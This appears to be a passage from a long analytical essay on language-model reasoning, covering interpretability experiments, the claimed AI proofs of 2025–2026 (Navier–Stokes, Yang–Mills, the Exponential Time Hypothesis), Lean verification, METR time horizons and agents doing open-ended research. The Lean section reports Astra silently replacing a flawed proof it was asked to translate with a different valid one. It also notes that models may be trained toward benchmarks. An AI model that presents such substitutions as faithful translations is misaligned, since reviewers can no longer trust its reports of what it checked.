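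Replacing the animal took effect earlier in the network than replacing the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses the animal to find the number. If the spider component already contained some of the number 8, both replacements should have taken effect at the same depth. Over 50 two-step questions, replacing the intermediate step produced the matching answer in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

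Gary Marcus complained that networks lack operations that work on whatever value a variable has. Replacing France with China inside the network made the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question, which is roughly the ability he said was missing. But across countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when applied at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The failures may come from the method, which can only find concepts that correspond to a single token, or the model may handle numbers in some other way.

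The researchers also gave Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and it answered 49 without writing out any steps. Inside the model, 21 became the most active word first, then 42 about 8% of the network's depth later, and 49 only in the final layers.

Removing the most active word components across a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero, but the model could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions. Performance on school arithmetic fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers infer that the written steps store information the network would otherwise have to hold internally. This is some of the best evidence that written steps help produce the answer, because the experiment compares the same problems with and without them in a network that has lost much of its internal storage.

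### How far models get without writing

Reasoning that a model doesn't write out seems to be short. In cup experiments by He and colleagues, small networks with two layers could follow about 8 rearrangements in one pass, those with four about 30, and those with eight about 110. These networks had trained only on this task, so a language model of the same depth would probably manage far fewer.

Without their chains of thought, the four open models still solved between 13% and 33% of MATH-500 problems, and the largest model did best. Some of those answers may have come from memory. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) finds that models answering directly are excellent at addition but very poor at multiplication and division. They did better when allowed many reasoning tokens, but a single calculation then took 5,000 to 30,000 tokens.

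Meaningless filler can make a model's answers slightly more accurate. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on short questions with an unstated intermediate result. On questions that required adding two facts, 50 dots raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and 50 counting tokens raised Kimi's from 27.3% to 35.6%. The filler helped only when it came after the question, which suggests that the models used the extra positions to work on the question. These gains are much smaller than the 52 to 82 points that real chains added in mathematics.

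### People also invent explanations

Defenders of language models often reply that people are no better at describing their own thinking. Kambhampati and colleagues accept the premise, citing 1977 work by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson. People's later explanations of a decision are often meant to teach or persuade, and may reveal little about how they reached it. If an unfaithful explanation ruled out reasoning, people would often not count as reasoning either.

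The reply works against the demand that a model describe its own processing accurately. It is less useful for a chain of thought, which comes before the answer and is more like rough working than a later explanation. Someone who multiplies 47 by 89 on paper may be unable to say how she remembers that 7 × 9 is 63, but if you change a digit she has carried, her total will usually change. The models in He and colleagues' study met that standard on the cups, but many of the steps in Zhao and colleagues' tests did not. People's rough working also contains lines that don't affect the answer, but none of these studies measured how many.

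## What the mathematical results of 2025 and 2026 show

A mathematical proof is a chain of dependent steps, so a reader with the right training can judge it without knowing how its author thought of it. This holds even if half of a model's working contributed nothing to the proof. In the spring of 2025, language models were failing at proofs meant for school students. By the autumn of 2026, announced results from these models included some that specialists had wanted for decades. This is the strongest evidence so far that machines can reason as well as experts in at least one field, but people disagree about how much of the work was reasoning and how much was search.

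### From contest answers to open problems

In the spring of 2025, the best reasoning models did well in contests that require only a final number. *OpenAI Model Wins Gold at International Mathematical Olympiad* (Jackson, 2025) reports AIME scores of 86.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 88.9% for OpenAI's o3. But models scored poorly when people graded their full proofs for that year's US olympiad.

That July, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42. This was enough for a gold medal, which about 10% of the contestants won. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, used no tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind's silver-medal systems of 2024 had combined a language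 model with older search algorithms, so defenders of symbolic AI could claim less credit for the 2025 result. The medal was unofficial, and three former medallists marked the proofs for OpenAI. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that they had not followed the olympiad's guidelines.

FrontierMath, a set of advanced problems from Epoch AI, is harder. OpenAI claimed that o3 scored more than 25% on it, but Jackson reports that Epoch measured about 10%. On Tier 4, the hardest part, the best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. Epoch corrected the problems between those dates (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, June 2026), so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections can't account for most of such a large rise.

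FrontierMath problems have known answers. The first big claim that AI had solved open problems proved wrong within days. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing them, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, and OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake (The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*).

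Mathematicians then built First Proof, a February 2026 test of ten research problems whose solutions the proposers knew but had not published, so a model could not pass by retrieving them. Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI claimed to have solved six. When OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem in May, Bloom signed a companion paper to the proof, according to Live in the Future (2026).

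In August OpenAI published what it said were solutions by Astra to ten more open problems. Zvi's list, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, includes new limits on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture. Another result concerns two players who share quantum particles and must win many copies of a game at once. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved that their chance of winning every copy falls at least as fast as a power of the number of copies. Astra's theorem is that this chance falls exponentially. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recalls spending a couple of years on the subject as a graduate student and says the exponential version had remained one of his favourite problems.

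### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a moving fluid and are used to design aircraft and forecast weather. Mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could "blow up", meaning its speed would grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official problem description lists four statements, and proving any one of them would settle the matter. Under statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, while under C and D, some flow subject to a smooth force breaks down.

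On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. The solution starts with a fluid at rest and develops a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches. Its speed grows without bound while its total energy stays finite. The hard part is making the terms of the equation, such as acceleration and pressure, become enormous and still cancel so precisely that only a smooth force remains. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the result, if it holds up, as by a wide margin the most important proof that an AI model has found.

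Statement C of the Clay formulation explicitly allows a force to act on the fluid, so a flow under a force should satisfy the formulation, though The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treats this as an open question. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) points out that Statements A and B remain open, so nobody knows whether a fluid can blow up without such a force.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a system of many agents, which are copies of an unreleased model that work on a task and exchange messages. OpenAI calls the model significantly more capable than Astra. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet and run code. Staff gave the different versions of each problem, along with some easier problems, to separate groups of agents. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that the Euler equations, which describe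 a fluid without viscosity, can blow up with no outside force acting on the fluid.

Staff then moved agents to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler proof. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding system, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group, which had around 10,000 agents running at once, produced the proof about 88 hours after the first agents had started. Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean. *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) reports that work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, and that OpenAI puts the cost in the millions of dollars. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, that would be 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of full-time work for one person.

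### Who had the idea

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had already proved a blow-up for the Euler equations with a force. OpenAI says it began its work after hearing a rumour, which it later traced to them. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck denied this and said OpenAI had not used their "prompt or models or proof" (Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). OpenAI acknowledges that the pair solved the forced Euler problem first. It says anonymised data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it cannot rule this out.

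Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treats the dispute as a question of trust for researchers who put unpublished work into these companies' tools. The dispute also affects how much of the reasoning to credit to the machine, because finding a promising approach is a large part of solving a famous problem. Humans developed the approach used here, whoever is right about the rumour. Howlett reports that OpenAI's proof uses forcing, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed.

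### What a Lean check guarantees

Lean accepts a proof only if each line follows from the axioms, the definitions and the lines before it. If the code adds no axioms and does not use Lean's command for skipping a step, the conclusion holds and nobody has to trust the model. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, because Lean will also certify a theorem built on the wrong definition.

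Lean also gives no assurance about an accompanying paper in ordinary language. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a small example. The theorem says that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave Astra a wrong proof, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. At x = 0 that product is −1, while p(0) is 1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), where the square cannot be negative and x + 1 is not negative in the stated range. The theorem was true and Lean accepted it, but the original proof was still wrong.

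This happens because a system translating a proof keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it. If the original argument is faulty, the system can succeed only by finding a different one. Astra's substitution is a failure of translation, although it is also respectable mathematics.

Bastounis and his colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in OpenAI's paper, *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*, bounds the derivatives of the solution to an auxiliary equation by the derivatives of its input F. For derivatives of the solution up to order m,

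- the paper uses derivatives of F up to order m + 4
- the Lean code uses derivatives of F up to order m + 5

The Lean version is weaker because it assumes more about F. The two arguments sum different infinite series, one with terms that shrink as the inverse third power of frequency and the other as the inverse fourth. In the second example, a bound on the effect of pressure, the Lean code proves a different inequality by a different method and does not use a theorem that the paper cites.

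None of this shows that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim it is. The Lean code proves the final theorem with its weaker lemma, so the theorem doesn't need the stronger one. Anders Hansen, the Cambridge mathematician who led the study, thinks the code reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*). In either case, an AI system wrote a valid proof. But if the paper has a gap, Astra filled it while translating, and the 88-hour effort deserves less of the credit.

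The study also proves that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. It classifies this task as harder than the halting problem, the problem of determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't predict how often a translator will misread an ordinary paper.

Lean proofs were rare until recently because they took so much work, which Cook calls "excruciatingly tedious" in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026). AI has reduced that work. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that a start-up's agents turned the Stacks Project, a reference work of some 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of checked code. A verifier now covers much more of mathematics than it did in 2025.

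### The October announcements

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, which formed 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems. In November, Mehta gave the number of manuscripts as 719. The difference could come from withdrawals or a different way of counting.

Three larger claims followed on 26 October. The first grew out of the Kakeya conjecture, which says that a set containing a needle pointing in every direction must have full dimension. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved the three-dimensional case in 2025. OpenAI's model worked on the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. A wave can focus very sharply for an instant, and the conjecture limits how sharply it can focus on average over time. A proof for every dimension would also prove the Kakeya conjecture for every dimension, as 爱范儿's *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026) explains.

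The second claim was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Suppose you have n switches and a list of rules, each about three of the switches, and want to know whether some setting satisfies every rule. Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts. If the hypothesis is true, better methods can reduce the base from 2 to a smaller number, but can't bring it arbitrarily close to 1. For any number c greater than 1, OpenAI's algorithm would take fewer than c^n steps once n is large enough. It would still be too slow to settle whether P equals NP. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper but still refutes the hypothesis.

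The third claim was about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Another Millennium Prize Problem asks for proof that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and has a "mass gap", meaning its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI claimed to have proved only that the theory exists. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who kept it private at first. On 10 November they said they were satisfied, having checked that the million or so lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. They also said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof (Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*).

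Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, disputes that this solves half of the prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he quotes the official description, which excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory. He says OpenAI's proof is exactly the kind excluded. Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten wrote that description. Jaffe sits on the committee, and Witten calls the proof a "very important milestone", so the result seems substantial even if Woit is right about the prize.

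| Claim | Lean check | Outside judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blow-up with a force | Theorem proved; code and paper differ | Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution; mathematicians are still working through the paper |
| Local smoothing, and so Kakeya, in every dimension | Reported the day after the proof | OpenAI released the output for experts to study |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | Slightly weaker bound, still sufficient | Review under way at the end of October, with no verdict |
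| Pure Yang–Mills theory exists | Theorem proved in about a million lines | Committee satisfied on 10 November; Woit says it falls outside the prize problem |

The committee released the full Yang–Mills manuscript in late November. Woit calls its assessments of OpenAI's related claims about more realistic particle theories "highly incomplete" (*The Shepherds Release the Flock*).

### Failed attempts and missing information

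Announcements of solved problems don't show how often a model fails. The October release contains roughly one group of results for every eleven problems attempted. In Epoch AI's own trial, a pre-release version of Astra with a fixed budget solved only two of 68 Erdős problems.

Two out of 68 is a low success rate, but people had already tried these problems and failed, and a specialist given the same 68 problems and a few days would most likely solve none. The rate is better evidence than announced successes of what to expect from the next attempt, because a company that can pay for thousands of attempts will have successes to announce every month even if the model fails nine times in ten.

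Outsiders can't repeat most of these experiments. Mathematicians have objected that a claim to have solved a problem from a single prompt can't be replicated without the model, which OpenAI has not released. On Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's own account includes follow-up prompts and ideas transferred between groups. The Next Web says that only organisations with similar budgets could reproduce such a result. OpenAI's advisory panel of mathematicians asked AI companies to publish how they select problems and to stop giving chosen experts early access (UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*).

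Some objections are about understanding, because a proof that nobody can follow may settle a question but teach mathematicians very little. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped formulate the Exponential Time Hypothesis and is helping organise the review of its disproof, would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind it (The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*). At the Royal Society in October, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said that the companies were doing only one part of the job.

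### Expert reasoning or expensive search

On one reading, machines now reason at the level of the best mathematicians, at least on well-posed problems, because they have solved problems that specialists tried and failed to solve. The results also cover many fields, and OpenAI credits them to general-purpose models. One proof runs to more than a thousand pages, which is far beyond the slow progress that Rafael Harth forecast in early 2025.

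The other reading is that these systems search on an enormous scale, using concepts and strategies that people supplied, in a subject where answers can be checked automatically. Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at Wits University in Johannesburg, makes this case about Yang–Mills. He says the theory was known, a strategy existed, and a computer could check the answer line by line (Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*). Tadeusz Balaban developed the strategy in the 1980s. Witten told Mint that with "ten Balabans" the proof would have been finished by the 1990s, which suggests that the machine contributed sustained effort.

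The clearest example of search is the work on elliptic curves, which are given by equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b. A curve's "rank" measures how many independent starting points are needed to generate all its solutions in fractions. Since August 2026, people using AI have raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. By one participant's estimate, they and others examined about 10^19 curves, and three reached 32. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, every record curve came from a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Andrej Dujella of the University of Zagreb called AI "a real participant in the search" but pointed out that a person had built the geometric object behind the records.

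Blind search can't explain the Navier–Stokes result in the same way. With 130 billion tokens, the agents could have written about a million drafts of a 120-page paper. That is a tiny fraction of the possible papers of that length, since nearly every sentence could continue in thousands of ways. The model must have ruled out most bad arguments internally, or the agents must have done so by criticizing each other. Harth doubted that language models could assess their own thoughts in this way.

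The order of events also counts against giving the verifier all the credit. In a statement reproduced in Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, OpenAI dates its ordinary-language Yang–Mills proof to 9 September and the Lean version to 16 October. OpenAI says it disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis one day before the Lean check (Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*), and the Navier–Stokes proof also came before its Lean check. So Lean does not seem to have guided these proofs step by step, although the agents could run code and OpenAI has not said whether they ever ran Lean. Lean probably did influence which proofs the public saw. Hansen's study adds a complication, because a later Lean proof may repair the argument it is supposed to confirm.

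The two readings overlap more than their supporters admit. Nwadike and colleagues treat reasoning as a kind of search, and mathematicians also try many approaches using concepts that others invented. If the standard is an expert's ability to prove a stated theorem, the Navier–Stokes theorem and its Lean proof meet it, whatever happens to the paper. But the results don't show what a single model can do alone at a person's pace, and OpenAI's staff chose the problems and moved the agents towards the most promising one. In an IEEE Spectrum article that Willison (2026) quotes, Terence Tao imagines a lasting division of this kind, in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work.

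### Whether any result contains a new concept

Steven Byrnes's objection, that language models inherit their concepts from people, would lose much of its force if a model invented a concept that mathematicians found useful. The best candidate is the novel auxiliary equation that 爱范儿 says the local smoothing proof introduces. Mathematicians often invent such equations for a single proof and never use them again. They call one a concept only if it later helps with other problems, and nobody could know within weeks of the proof whether this one will.

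The other results are weaker evidence. The Navier–Stokes result uses an external forcing term, and the Yang–Mills result builds on Balaban's methods. Woit, a hostile reader, sees little in the Yang–Mills manuscript "in the way of the new ideas that will be necessary". On elliptic curves, Lewis Combes of the University of Sydney sees no hint that anyone, human or machine, has a method for reaching arbitrarily high ranks.

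The case of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is harder to judge. Most experts believed the hypothesis, so a model that only repeated their papers would have defended it. But Anthropic announced a nearly identical disproof within hours of OpenAI's, and both companies say that their models found it on 16 October (Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*). When two systems reach the same argument on the same day, the ingredients were probably already in the literature. People make simultaneous discoveries too, though, and historians don't usually treat that as evidence that neither discoverer had an original idea. At the end of October no human had read either proof in full, so nobody could say whether they contained a new concept.

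## Long tasks and questions with no quick check

The mathematical problems that models solved in 2026 were precisely stated, and a computer could check many of the final proofs. Sceptics expect models to keep failing at long chains of dependent reasoning steps, where one early mistake can ruin the rest. They also expect models to fail where nobody can check an answer quickly, as when a scientist has to choose which experiment to run next.

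### The argument from accumulating errors

A language model chooses each token based on everything it has already written, including its mistakes. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) names Yann LeCun among several researchers who argued informally that such models are "exponentially diverging diffusion processes". Small risks of error compound over many steps, as they did over the moves of the Tower of Hanoi. If every step has the same chance e of going wrong and a single error ruins the result, the chance of completing n steps is (1 − e)^n. A model with a 99% chance of getting each step right has an 80% chance of completing 22 steps, a 50% chance of completing 69, a 37% chance of completing 100, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000.

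The argument holds only if mistakes are permanent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a formal version, which assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. That assumption is reasonable for a text that has to match a reference, because a wrong sentence stays on the page. It doesn't fit a chain of thought, where only the final answer counts and the model can reject an impossible result and start again.

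The formula also treats every token as equally risky. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, separate the k key tokens, on which the answer depends, from the rest, which the context makes nearly certain:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, of which 20 are key tokens with an error rate of 1% and the other 980 have an error rate of 0.001%. The chance of a correct answer is 0.99^20 × 0.99999^980, or 81%. Longer answers are still riskier if they contain more key tokens, but the chance of success falls much more slowly with length than the original formula predicts.

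A model can also complete longer tasks if it fixes its own errors. If it makes errors on 1% of steps but finds and fixes nine out of ten of them, its effective error rate is 0.1% per step, and its chance of success doesn't fall to 50% until step 693.

Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave models the plan and knowledge they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. Models that answered without a chain of thought made more errors per step after earlier errors. When Qwen3 wrote a chain of thought, its accuracy was still fairly stable at the 100th turn. LeCun's argument, if anything, understated the problem for models that answer directly, but thinking before each step seems to remove much of it.

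### METR's time horizons

The research organisation METR has the best-known data on longer work. It tests agents (models that act through software tools) on 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task, fits a curve of success rate against human completion time, and reports the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

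METR tries to choose tasks that are hard to split up. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. A more typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
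| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's January 2026 table. In March, METR (2026) described a statistical correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

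The last figure is only a lower bound. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos Preview was still the newest model on its chart in early September 2026. When METR (2026) enlarged the task suite in January, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more but had measured human times for only five, so it estimated the rest. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval was 2.3 times the central estimate. In a note on the measure's limitations from METR (2026), one of its main authors complains that many people overstate its precision.

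Developers may also have trained their models for the test, perhaps unintentionally. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks, all on publicly known topics. Training on similar topics could easily distort one model's figure, but it is a less convincing explanation for a twelvefold rise in a year, because METR added tasks to the suite during that time.

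### The gap between 50% and 80%

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a model in which every minute of a task carries the same risk of failure. Each agent then has a half-life, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. The model also implies that an agent's 50% horizon is ln(0.5) / ln(0.8), or about 3.1, times its 80% horizon. METR's first figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 4, which was close enough given the noise. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from their mistakes.

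Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon was about 11 times its 80% horizon on METR's original suite. On the larger suite the ratio was closer to 8, with horizons of 320 and 42 minutes. Fixing a constant share of errors can't explain these ratios. If an agent fixes nine out of ten errors, both horizons become ten times longer, so their ratio stays at 3.1, the value for a constant error rate.

The ratio would be larger if the risk of failure fell as a task went on. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve that allows this:

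success at length t = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The risk is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is lower. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, which persuaded Ord to abandon the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Ord puts most models at about 0.6 and people at about 0.37. These values imply ratios of 6.6 and 21, so people with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better than the agent on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

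Uneven difficulty can produce the same curve. Suppose that 30% of the tasks of every length are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and the other 70% are easy, with a half-life of five hours. Its 50% horizon is then about 146 minutes, 11 times its 80% horizon of about 13 minutes, even though the risk of failure is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025, and Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a horizon curve alone cannot rule it out. In METR's data, tasks of similar length do differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest.

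Zhao used repeated runs to test whether an agent's risk of failure stays constant during a task. If it does, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task with the same risk per hour. If agents succeed twice at the shorter task more often than once at the longer one, the risk must rise as the task goes on. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling risk in any model. For all five leading models in METR's older data, the risk seemed to rise, which would fit LeCun's argument. But in the newer data this result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The apparent rise could also mean that the difficulty of tasks for agents increases faster than the time people need to do them.

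The 80% figures are disputed. Jonas Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, models the differences in difficulty directly and estimates that the best model had an 80% horizon of only about six minutes for a task picked at random. A statistician who works with METR used a similar approach and got figures about twice METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty.

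The wide gap therefore doesn't show whether agents recover from their mistakes. A falling risk would suggest that they do. To find out, researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths and plant errors to see whether the agent repairs them.

### Harth's forecast

In February 2025, Rafael Harth forecast steady progress, measured in steps of reasoning, with no regular doubling. He added in the discussion of his post that progress measured in hours would be somewhat faster, because people need more than twice as long for twice as many steps, but still not exponential. A commenter thought horizons would double every four to six months.

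METR's record fits the commenter's forecast much better. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from one hour to about 12, doubling roughly every three and a half months. It had risen by 154 minutes in the first half of that year, so the same rise in the second half would have brought it to only about six hours. Moss found that exponential growth, accelerating growth and growth that eventually levels off all fit the data about equally well. A more flexible curve, which could have shown slower-than-exponential growth, gave no support for it.

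Steps and hours are different scales, however. If the time people need grew with the cube of the number of steps, a twelvefold rise in hours would mean only 2.3 times as many steps. A model could then have gone from four steps to nine in a year, gaining one about every two and a half months, much as Harth expected. But a cubic relation is steep, and nobody has measured the actual relation between steps and hours.

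Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, measured how the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI changes with the time they take humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rises fairly steadily with each doubling of the time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress up to 2025 less impressive than it looks, but not the progress since then, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed the easier range.

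The record is strong evidence against slow, steady gains on tasks that can be checked automatically, which Harth considered the easiest type. It provides little evidence about inventing concepts or about reasoning whose results are hard to verify. His forecast that AGI will take more than ten years cannot be confirmed before 2035.

### Research questions with no answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that no program can grade. They took the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike its training data. An agent running Claude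 Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model and rented processors to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then graded the result as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. Kirgis and colleagues had polled the collaborators beforehand, and nine of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors instead.

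The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them quickly. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried several signals that might reveal a change in the data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed, which Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called "a huge leap".

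AI reviewers had already pointed out many of the faults the human graders found. The agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of trying a different approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. This agent did better in that it found a real dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and made no new contribution.

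Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they had publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself without limit. No human researcher got the same six days, so the comparison is with specialists who had worked on the questions for months. More time would probably not have fixed the papers, because the graders complained mainly about the choice of experiments and the conclusions, and neither agent used all its resources. The study did not include Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited that model's abilities in AI research.

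The agents that succeeded on Navier–Stokes had an exact statement to prove, and OpenAI's staff steered them towards the most promising approach. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to choose their approach themselves, which was one of the things they did worst.

### How often researchers step in

Companies have data on many more tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

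The figures come from an AI classifier, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. An intervention doesn't always mean the agent was failing, since a researcher may have changed her mind. Even so, an agent with a time horizon of 16 hours should complete most tasks of four to eight hours without help.

Part of the difference probably comes from the tasks. METR writes complete instructions for its tasks and times people who are new to them, while a researcher's request often depends on last week's experiments and what her colleagues have already tried. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of by an automatic test, which can pass code that is too untidy for anyone else to use.

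### Ability, feedback or knowledge

Agents might fail at open-ended work because they reason badly, because developers had no good way to train them for it, or because they lack information a professional would have.

Some of the failures do look like bad reasoning. Several unsuccessful signals don't prove that every signal will fail, and a good undergraduate should know this. But the agent's own reviewer made the same objection, so the model could recognise the error when its job was to look for errors. In Harth's terms, its assessor worked but had too little influence on what the agent did next. A cleaner test would hide a known effect in an artificial dataset, give the agent full information and a precise question, and let it design the experiments. The researchers would know the answer, but the agent could not check it. If agents still often missed the effect, unclear standards and missing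 background could not be the reason.

Arvind Narayanan attributes this to a lack of verifiers. Expert reviewers of research are too slow to grade the millions of attempts that reinforcement learning can need, and they often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. AI reviewers would be cheaper, but nobody knows how accurate they are. Both of the agents' papers deserved rejection, so even a reviewer that rejected every paper would have judged them correctly.

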